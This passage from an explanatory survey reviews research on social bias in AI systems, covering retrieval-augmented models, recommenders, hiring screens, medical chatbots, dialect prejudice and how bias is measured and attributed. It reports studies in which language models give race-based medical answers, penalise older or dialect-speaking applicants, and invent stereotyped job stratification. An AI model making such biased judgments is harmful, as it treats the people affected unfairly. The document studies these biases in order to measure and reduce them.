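*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) found that model size gave less protection against bias from retrieved text. The models answered questions whose only correct answer was "unknown", such as who the secretary was when a man and a woman arrived late for a meeting. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. When the retriever searched a collection made up only of stereotyped sentences, gender bias rose from −0.5 to 12.2 in Qwen2.5 72B and from 2.1 to 9.7 in OpenAI's o4-mini.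 All 16 models became more biased, though some of the increases were not statistically significant.

These results are compatible because the first study used whatever a web search returned, while the second supplied ten sentences chosen for their stereotypes. A stereotype is also easier to recognise when a question asks for agreement with it than when it only influences a guess. The retrieved sentences had much less effect when the question came with enough evidence to answer it.

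The choice of retriever affected bias less than the slant of the collection did. With a mixed collection, 46% of the documents BM25 found were stereotyped, compared with 59% for Contriever, but GPT-3.5's bias was higher with BM25 (17.4 against 9.8). The share of stereotyped documents is evidently a poor predictor of bias in the answer. All four models tested were less biased when another model first summarised the documents neutrally.

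Retrieving ordinary text can reduce bias in a small model. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found that Llama 3 8B's score on a combined stereotype test fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia text and to 2.31 with C4. They suggest that varied documents dilute the model's own associations. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4. Reasoning without documents gave 2.77, so the increase seems to come from the combination. They ran each test only once, and the models in these studies are much weaker than today's, but the result is worth checking because current chatbots routinely combine search with reasoning.

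### Retrievers that favour machine-written text

Some retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contained both. They measured preference by subtracting the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher-ranked results more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though some of the differences were not significant. The other eight gave mixed results.

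To find the cause, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had not learned from labelled examples and trained them on MS MARCO, a large collection of labelled search results. On passages from the same collection, one retriever's score went from 0.384 in favour of human text to 0.053 in favour of machine text. The other two also shifted toward machine text. The base encoders stayed the same, so the labelled examples must have caused the change.

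Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable and used slightly more specific words than other passages, and machine-written text has the same features. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these features as signs of relevance. Predictability had only a very weak correlation with the retrievers' scores (−0.03 at most), so it can't fully explain their preference for machine-written text. In the embeddings, the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages also pointed in much the same direction as the difference between machine and human text. Removing that direction reduced the preference. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar correction for gender in word embeddings.

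If machine-written pages contain more stereotypes than human-written ones, a retriever that favours machine-written pages would pass more stereotypes to the next model, even if it had no preference between groups of people. Huang and colleagues did not test this. The generator may offset part of the retriever's preference. Dehghan and McDonald cite a study in which models relied more on human-written documents when the prompt labelled each author as a person or a machine.

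### Language models as recommenders

Recommenders have long favoured items that are already popular. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that popular items appear in more recorded interactions, so they get more updates during training and carry more weight. Users then see and click on these items more often, which adds to the imbalance.

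A language model can instead compare descriptions of the items with descriptions of what a user liked, which seems to reduce popularity bias. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models used without further training often show less of this bias than older recommenders, though they can also amplify it and add stereotypes of their own. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared how often less popular items appeared among the models' right and wrong predictions and found that popularity bias persisted.

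A language model that has never seen a recommender's records can still show a shared-cause bias towards famous films, because people both watch and write about them more. The bias becomes partly inherited when developers fine-tune the model on click records or put a user's history in the prompt, because an earlier recommender influenced which items people could click. To measure the inherited part, developers could fine-tune a second copy on clicks from a period when the site showed items at random, then compare the two models.

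## Generative models in tasks once done by predictive systems

Employers, hospitals and courts used software to score people years before chatbots. When a language model takes over one of these decisions, it usually replaces the old software, but the records that software learned from remain. They can reach the new model through its pretraining text, which includes old medical advice and decades of writing about who does which job. They can also be in a prompt, if an employer supplies past hiring decisions as examples, or in fine-tuning data, if a developer reuses the old system's training files. The resulting bias is therefore usually shared-cause bias, because both systems learned it from the same records.

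### Hiring

In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. According to a 2018 Reuters report, the company trained it on résumés received over ten years, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made it ignore these terms but could not be sure it wouldn't use other details that indirectly reveal gender. The company eventually gave up the project.

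A language model can show a similar bias without being trained on Amazon's data. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put names typical of Black or white men and women on otherwise identical résumés, then checked which versions the models placed closest to the job descriptions. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. These percentages don't measure the size of the advantage.

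Chatbots have given less uniform results, some in the opposite direction. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an experiment with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by just a few percentage points. But *Open source AI hiring bots favor men* (Claburn, 2025) reports on a study in which openly available models recommended men more often than women, particularly for well-paid jobs.

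Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how developers train models after pretraining. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and finished versions of ten open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, all released in 2025 or later. Each model read a vacancy and two applicant profiles, then chose which applicant to interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. With 76 occupations, ten pairs of applicants for each, eight versions of each pair and 20 repetitions, each model made 121,600 choices.

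Most of the finished models slightly favoured Black and female applicants, but all ten disfavoured older ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Further training reduced the penalty for Black applicants in Google's Gemma 3 from 7.1 points to 0.2, but it gave IBM's Granite 4, which had no age penalty before, one of 10 points. On average, the finished models were 3.6 points less likely than the base models to choose an older applicant, and the age penalty grew in eight of the ten.

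This doesn't prove that the later training data contained new prejudice against older workers. A base model that handles the task poorly chooses more randomly, which makes any preference look weaker. The applicants' qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the finished models'. But if greater consistency were the only cause, every existing bias should have grown, and the penalty for Black applicants shrank in some models. Bone and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found that most of its age bias appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. The same stage also produced the biggest improvement in choosing qualified applicants.

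### Rejection by several employers at once

An applicant whom one recruiter dislikes can try another employer, but this helps less if both use the same software. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar systems an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies its effects in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with online games from the company pymetrics, which used an earlier kind of system, not a language model. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, so those employees set the standard for a good applicant.

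When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That passes the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the guideline for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, describes the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the study may have missed other affected positions.

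The same people also faced repeated rejection. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the system had rejected people independently at its average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead of this average and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, most of which presumably did not share a screening system. Repeated rejection in that experiment was no more common than chance would produce.

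Bommasani and colleagues had the company pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52. But it is difficult for applicants to find the positions whose models would pass them. In a simulation where people applied to jobs similar to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

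Bone and colleagues measured the same problem in language models. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person most of the time.

| | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Excluded, least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Excluded, most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If the models' preferences were ten independent coin tosses, about 1.1% of applicants would be excluded (11 of 1,024 possible results). Most of the agreement beyond that seems to concern qualifications, which is what an employer would want. Older applicants are still excluded more often than younger ones (20.1% compared with 14.5%). The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because every model compared an applicant with the same rival, while real applicants face different competitors at each employer.

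*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that a shared algorithm must exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking, because each firm has to choose from the candidates who haven't yet been hired. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many different ones are to share that bias, but varied algorithms can exclude a group in other ways. The hiring argument works for firms that keep going down a list until they fill the job, but less well for a screen like pymetrics, where a person below the cutoff is still rejected after better-scoring applicants have found work.

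### Medicine

Doctors estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, partly on the theory that they have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. This made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, and could delay treatment or a transplant. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the Mass General Brigham hospital system reclassified one in three of its Black patients when it removed race from its formula.

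Software that never sees a patient's race can also be biased if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future healthcare costs, as a proxy for illness. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. As with re-arrest, switching to a language model would not help unless its developers also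 changed the target, in this case from costs to illness.

The old formulas also reached chatbots, but in a different way. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on nine questions about outdated formulas and racial myths, asking each question five times. Two doctors checked every answer. All four models gave some race-based answers. GPT-4 wrote that normal lung function is 10–15% lower in Black people, and all four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. None claimed that white people have larger brains.

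The models probably learned the formulas from medical writing, which didn't require the calculators that used them. Books and web pages that teach a formula can remain available after official bodies withdraw it. Omiye and colleagues suggest that feedback from human raters may have corrected the models on notorious subjects but missed less familiar mistakes. The models gave race-based answers about the lungs only when the question mentioned race, but ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race in kidney calculations even when the question didn't mention it.

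Newer models do better on some tests:

- *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on written cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had four between them. The study made 108 such comparisons across the three models, and chance alone would produce about five significant results.
- In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment when the prompt described a patient as Black, Asian or Middle Eastern instead of white. It gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis and Asian patients a slightly better one.
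- *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* had OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions. Compared with American health statistics, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44% and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%.

The largest disparities appeared when models invented patients rather than diagnosing them. A model may have learned that a disease is more common in one group, but not by how much. The invented cases could mislead medical students or become biased synthetic data. None of these three studies repeats Omiye and colleagues' questions, so they can't show whether newer models still repeat the old formulas.

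### Dialect, faces and character

How a person writes can correlate with race, as some of the inputs to COMPAS did. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave language models texts in African American Language (AAL) or standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked about the person who would say them. One set of texts had the same meaning in both dialects, so differences in content could not explain the results.

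The models matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAL speakers and 62.1% of the others. When they had to sentence a murderer to either life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of AAL speakers and 22.8% of the others.

These were forced choices based on a few words, unlike court decisions, so the study doesn't predict how a legal assistant with a full case file would behave. But it shows that deleting race from a file is not enough to prevent racial bias if the file includes a defendant's own words. The newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested was GPT-4, from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the bias in current chatbots.

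*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* tested more recent models by having them choose the more competent-looking person from pairs of faces. GPT-4o made the choice that matches human stereotypes in 87.8% of 600 trials, GPT-5 in 94.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 95.7%. If the task is to say who looks competent, these answers may simply be accurate reports of what people think. They become harmful if an employer treats them as a measure of competence.

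### What models state and how they decide

Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about Black people directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave mostly positive descriptions, but they described AAL speakers in terms more negative than any stereotypes of Black Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training with human feedback improved the models' descriptions of Black people but did not reduce their bias against the dialect.

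A plausible explanation is that raters recognise an insult to a named group, so their feedback discourages it, but they rarely compare how a model responds to the same request in two dialects. An audit that only asks a model about a group would miss this difference in treatment. To detect it, an audit has to change a detail such as the dialect or a name and compare the model's decisions.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for hidden bias in the models' reasoning itself. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published Lai's work on this subject in November 2026. The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, replacing reaction time with the number of tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In one condition, they told the model to always link men with career and women with family, and in the other to do the reverse. They then asked it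 to categorise a name such as "Steve". They ran ten of these tests on five models, using the word lists that Caliskan and colleagues used in their study of embeddings.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction contradicted the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller differences in eight. On most of the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the association, and it often mentioned the Implicit Association Test in its reasoning. It also refused more stereotypical tasks than counter-stereotypical ones, whereas 85% of o3-mini's refusals were for counter-stereotypical tasks.

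This experiment measures how much reasoning a model uses, not whether it discriminates. The instruction determines the correct answer in both conditions, so a model can use extra tokens and still answer correctly. The models also used more tokens to link insects with pleasant words, which suggests that unfamiliar combinations in general take more reasoning. All five models date from 2025 and are much less capable than today's.

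There is some evidence that hidden associations affect decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly weaken the associations. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning selectively reduced them on a test in which models sort words between two groups. Developers therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make a model's decisions fairer.

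### Biases that no old record contains

Language models can also have biases that the old systems never had. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* found that models favour résumés they wrote over human-written ones of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple measures aimed at a model's ability to recognise its own writing cut this preference by more than half.

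An experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago is a more serious challenge to the idea that models only repeat past biases. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game set in an invented town with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model was given a vacancy, chose an applicant from one of the groups, and was told whether that person had succeeded. The jobs ranged from lawyer and doctor to childcare aide and janitor. In the main experiment, every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, regardless of group.

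The models still began to reserve certain kinds of jobs for certain groups. Wu and colleagues measured this with a stratification index, which is higher when jobs and groups are more closely tied. People who played the same game scored 0.84, while frontier models averaged 1.39. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 15 models, of which OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. Newer and larger models generally stratified more, even though they tend to do better on ordinary bias tests.

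A simple calculation explains how this can happen without any prejudice at the start. Suppose a recruiter estimates each group's success rate as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

and always picks the group with the highest estimate. Every group starts at 1/2. If the first Tufa lawyer succeeds, the estimate for the Tufa rises to 2/3 while the others stay at 1/2, so the recruiter picks another Tufa. The recruiter will try a different group only if Tufa failures come to outnumber successes. With a 90% success rate, the chance of that ever happening is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the first group to get the job keeps it permanently, and the recruiter never discovers that the others are just as good. Courts face a similar selective labels problem with the defendants they detain.

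The calculation also predicts that a low success rate should reduce stratification, since early failures push the recruiter to try other groups. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%, stratification did fall, although most models still stratified more than random choice would. They also gave the groups slightly different abilities and tested two models. After 40 rounds, the models picked the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four groups. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference, so the models had not found a pattern that becomes useful when abilities differ.

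The models could not have learned from training text that the Tufa make good lawyers, so they did not inherit these stereotypes. Their tendency to stop exploring early may still come from training, which rewards successful answers. People have the same tendency. The game also leaves out most of what a recruiter would know. When Wu and colleagues switched to a refugee resettlement task and added each person's age and education, average stratification fell by 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The danger is greatest for an AI agent that remembers the results of earlier decisions, because a model that assesses each résumé separately has no such feedback to learn from.

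Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes, but a bonus for variety worked much better. Each hire earned an extra 1 / (1 + n) points, where n was the number of earlier hires from the same group for that kind of job. The first hire from a group earned one extra point, and the fourth earned a quarter of a point. With this bonus, almost every model except Google's Gemini assigned jobs more evenly than people given the same incentive. If groups really do differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education, the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires.

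## Measuring inheritance and separating it from a shared cause

Any study of inheritance has to estimate how biased the generative model would have been if the earlier system had been different. Researchers can train a second model, change one part of a finished system, look for patterns across many models, or test outputs. Each approach also needs a measure of bias, and often a classifier to label the outputs. A poor measure or an old classifier can produce a false difference or hide a real one.

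### Four study designs

The most convincing design compares two models that differ in only one component, such as the pair OpenAI trained with and without its image filters. Both models start from the same collection and are given the same prompts, so subtracting one result from the other removes any bias they share and leaves the effect of the component, plus chance.

Suppose one model draws women in 30% of its 500 pictures and another does so in 25% of its 500. The margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 5.5 points, so the models might not differ at all. Generating more pictures reduces the margin of error. But training also starts from random numbers, so two models with identical components can still turn out differently, and only repeated training shows by how much. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained image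 generators from three random starting points and found that the share of pictures with a given attribute was usually about the same. This is reassuring, but few developers could afford to check it for a commercial model by repeating the training.

Replacing one part of a finished system takes less compute, and it works well for parts that detach easily, such as retrievers. It measures only the part's current effect, so replacing CLIP in an image generator would miss the effect CLIP had when it filtered the training data. Replacing one biased encoder with another, as Ramos and colleagues did, can also miss a bias that every version passes on.

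Correlation across many models or many occupations is weaker evidence of inheritance, because a shared cause also produces it. Suppose two systems each pick up an occupation's bias from ordinary English and add independent random error with a quarter of the variance of the shared bias. Their biases will correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, although neither has influenced the other. The actual correlation between word2vec and GloVe was 0.81.

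Girrbach and colleagues found a shared cause of this kind in image data. The gender balance of LAION-400M's pictures largely predicted the gender of the people Stable Diffusion drew for a social category. It also explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the gender bias of a CLIP model trained on that dataset, depending on the test pictures. Stable Diffusion does not contain that CLIP model. Systems that follow the same data this closely will resemble each other even if neither helped to build the other. But OpenAI's CLIP had filtered the dataset, so part of the shared cause may itself be inherited from that earlier model.

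The simplest design is an audit of one model's outputs. It can show that a bias exists and measure its size, which may be all an employer or a regulator needs, but it can't identify where the bias came from.

### Three measures of association

The test that Caliskan and colleagues used on embeddings is called the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y (say, two groups of occupations), by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female words). For each target word w:

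s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to A − average cosine similarity of w to B

The effect size is then

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose s is 0.06 for "doctor" and 0.10 for "engineer", but −0.08 for "nurse" and −0.04 for "librarian". The two pairs average 0.08 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.084, so d = 0.14 / 0.084 = 1.67. If every s were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.67. A large effect size therefore means the two sets of words separate cleanly, but the associations may still be too weak to affect anything.

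Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) point out in *You Reap What You Sow* that researchers developed such tests for embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. In a large language model, a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, and outsiders often can't see the embeddings.

MaxSkew@k measures bias in search results. Software ranks pictures of people by how well they match a description that mentions no group, such as "a smart person". For each group a, researchers compare its share of the top k pictures, f(a), with its share of the whole collection, g(a):

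MaxSkew@k = the largest value of log[f(a) / g(a)] across the groups

If men appear in half the pictures in the collection and in 700 of the top 1,000 results, the score is log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34. A score of zero means the top results match the collection. Because the formula uses only the most over-represented group, the score can be low even when another group is seriously excluded. Suppose ten groups each make up a tenth of the collection, and one of them disappears from the top results while the others share its places equally. The score is only log(0.111 / 0.1) = 0.11.

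Directional bias amplification measures whether a model exaggerates the associations in its data. Ramos and colleagues applied it to systems that answer questions about pictures. For each group a and answer t:

Δ = share of a's pictures for which the model answers t − share for which t is correct

The score is the average of these differences, after reversing the sign of Δ wherever a and t occur together no more often than expected by chance. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and the right answer to "Where is this person?" is "kitchen" for 40% of the women and 20% of the men. The model predicts "kitchen" for 50% of the women and 15% of the men, and "elsewhere" for the rest. After the sign reversals, the four differences are 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, and their average is 0.075. A model that reproduced the data exactly would score zero, however stereotyped the data were.

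None of these three measures captures unequal performance. To measure it, Ramos and colleagues compared accuracy across groups after rescaling the accuracies to add up to 1. This makes groups easy to compare but discards the overall level of accuracy. A system with 80% accuracy for men and 60% for women gets the same score as one with 8% and 6%.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its answers

Intrinsic measures of bias use a model's embeddings or probabilities, as WEAT does. Extrinsic measures use the model's performance on a task, such as the gap in its error rates between male and female job applicants. It would be useful if the two agreed, because intrinsic tests take fewer resources and apply to every use of a model at once. Ramos and colleagues cite a theoretical proof that fairer embeddings lead to fairer results, but they also cite an experiment in which bias before further training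 had no effect on bias afterwards.

Part of the disagreement comes from the task, which can introduce biased examples or teach the model to ignore the association that the intrinsic test detected. The two tests may also measure different things, such as how close "nurse" is to "she" and how many errors the model makes about male nurses. Some of the mismatch disappears when researchers use the same measure before and after adaptation, as Mackraz and colleagues did with prompted models.

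Developers can also reduce the measured bias without removing the bias itself. Anthis and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg, who concluded in 2019 that methods like Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction for word embeddings mostly hide the bias, because words with similar stereotypes stay close to one another. "Nurse" may no longer be nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near other stereotypically female occupations, and a program trained on the embeddings can learn the bias from that.

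### Multiple-choice questions and stories

Extrinsic tests can also disagree with each other. Each question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is about two people from different groups and invites a stereotyped answer. In one, a man and a woman both leave graduate school, and the question is which of them decided to pursue a different career. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown".

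*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns BBQ into a writing test called BBG. In one item, the model being tested continues a story in which "one" of two characters leaves to marry and adopt children and "the other" leaves for a job with an uncle. GPT-4 then answers the BBQ question based on the finished story, which shows whether the model made the woman the one who left to start a family.

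Each story has two versions, with the characters introduced in opposite orders. If a model always makes "one" the first person mentioned, it produces a stereotyped story in one version and a counter-stereotyped story in the other, and Jin and colleagues count that pair as neutral. The bias score is

(stereotyped pairs − counter-stereotyped pairs) / all pairs

A pair counts as half if one of its stories is stereotyped or counter-stereotyped and the other is undecided. Suppose a model writes 100 pairs, of which 60 are neutral, 20 are fully stereotyped and 8 are fully counter-stereotyped. Another 8 have one stereotyped and one undecided story, and the last 4 have one counter-stereotyped and one undecided story. The score is ((20 + 4) − (8 + 2)) / 100 = 0.14.

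Jin and colleagues tested ten models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All ten leaned towards stereotypes, with scores between 0.10 and 0.18 in English and between 0.12 and 0.25 in Korean. These scores had no detectable relationship with the models' bias scores on BBQ in English (p = 0.83) and a slightly negative one in Korean (p = 0.048). Among models from the same company, the more capable ones tended to be less biased on the questions but more biased in the stories.

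With ten models, this experiment could have missed a modest positive relationship in English. The rankings were also unstable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average bias in the English stories, although its score varied a lot between runs, and the second highest in the Korean ones. All the models are now old. Still, a good BBQ score clearly did not guarantee unbiased stories. One plausible reason is that a question with "unknown" among its answers looks like a test of bias, which developers can train models to recognise, while a request to continue a story does not.

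More recent work also found that results depend on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested stereotyping on seven tasks, including decision-making, sentence completion and long-form writing, and attributed the differences between tasks to alignment training that redirects stereotypes without removing them. Researchers comparing two models for inherited bias should therefore use several tasks, including the one people will use the model for.

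### The amplification paradox

A generative model learns to reproduce its training data, so why would it exaggerate the biases in that data? Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this with Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations. For each occupation, they compared the percentage of women in generated pictures, G, with the percentage in training pictures whose captions named the occupation, T:

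amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

About 25% of the engineers in the training pictures were women, compared with 10% in the generated pictures. The training pictures were therefore 25 percentage points from an even split and the generated pictures 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all the occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", was 12.57 points.

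However, nearly 60% of the captions mentioned gender, while none of the prompts did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, for example, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

This can create apparent amplification by itself. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of 200 female and 800 male mechanics, and the captions leave out gender for 64 of the women (32%) and 560 of the men (70%). Women then make up about 10% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. A generator that has learned this distribution perfectly will draw about 10% women when the prompt is just "mechanic". That matches the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, but the generator will seem to have amplified the bias by about 10 points if its output is compared with the 20% in the whole dataset.

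Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions closer and closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Similar captions help partly because they narrow a word's meaning. Across all the captions, "president" also refers to the heads of companies and local associations, but the generator tends to draw American heads of state.

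The last row understates the problem because many of those captions state the person's gender, which the generator then follows 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with wording. After both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations whose skew changed direction between the training and generated pictures. They also could not separate the effect of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

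People who use image generators seldom copy training captions, so someone who types "mechanic" gets women in 10% of the images in the example above, whether the cause is the generator or the habits of caption writers. The cause does matter for the remedy, because if captions are responsible, developers can rewrite them to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. The paradox is also a good reason to prefer matched models. Both of OpenAI's generators received the same prompts, so a mismatch with the captions can't by itself explain why one drew fewer women than the other.

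Zhang and colleagues trained image generators that use neither text prompts nor guidance, mostly on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "male" and "smiling". On average, the share of faces with a given attribute differed between generated images and real photographs by 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes and 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree. This fits the view that generators mostly reproduce the proportions in their data, and that prompts, encoders and guidance account for much of any further shift. But celebrity portraits are far more uniform than pictures from the web, and BigGAN, an older type of generator, produced larger shifts than the best diffusion model despite similar image quality.

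### When the labelling classifier is biased

Almost every figure in these image studies depends on a classifier that labels people as men or women. Suppose the true share of women in a set of pictures is p. The classifier recognises a fraction TPR of the women and mislabels a fraction FPR of the men as women, so it reports

observed share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If p is 30%, TPR is 0.80 and FPR is 0.02, the classifier labels 24% + 1.4% = 25.4% of cases positive. If TPR is instead 0.65, it labels 20.9% positive.

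The lower rate is realistic for an old classifier. In *Gender Shades*, the worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only about 7% of lighter-skinned women. If a generator drew 30% women in both skin-tone groups and the FPR were still 0.02, an audit using that program would report about 21% women among darker-skinned people and about 29% among lighter-skinned people. The auditor would attribute the 8-point gap to the generator, although it came entirely from the classifier.

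Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first example, this is (0.254 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.30.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on images from two face generators and Stable Diffusion, after paying people to label thousands of them by hand. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave an estimate of 61%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. A classifier with 86% accuracy gave 53.2%, which would make the generator look almost balanced, and the correction raised that estimate to 63.6%.

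The error can also go the other way. With the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the people Stable Diffusion drew were women, but CLIP counted 20.3%. CLIP recognised nearly all the women and mislabelled only 2.5% of the men, but there were so many men that the mislabelled men outnumbered the missed women. Changing "an individual" to "a person" raised the true share of women to 54.8%, so the choice between two apparently neutral prompts affected the result far more than the classifier's errors did.

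Teo and colleagues conclude that measurement error casts doubt on several published methods for making generators fairer, whose reported improvements were between 0.3% and 2.4%. This goes too far if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on both generators. In that case

observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

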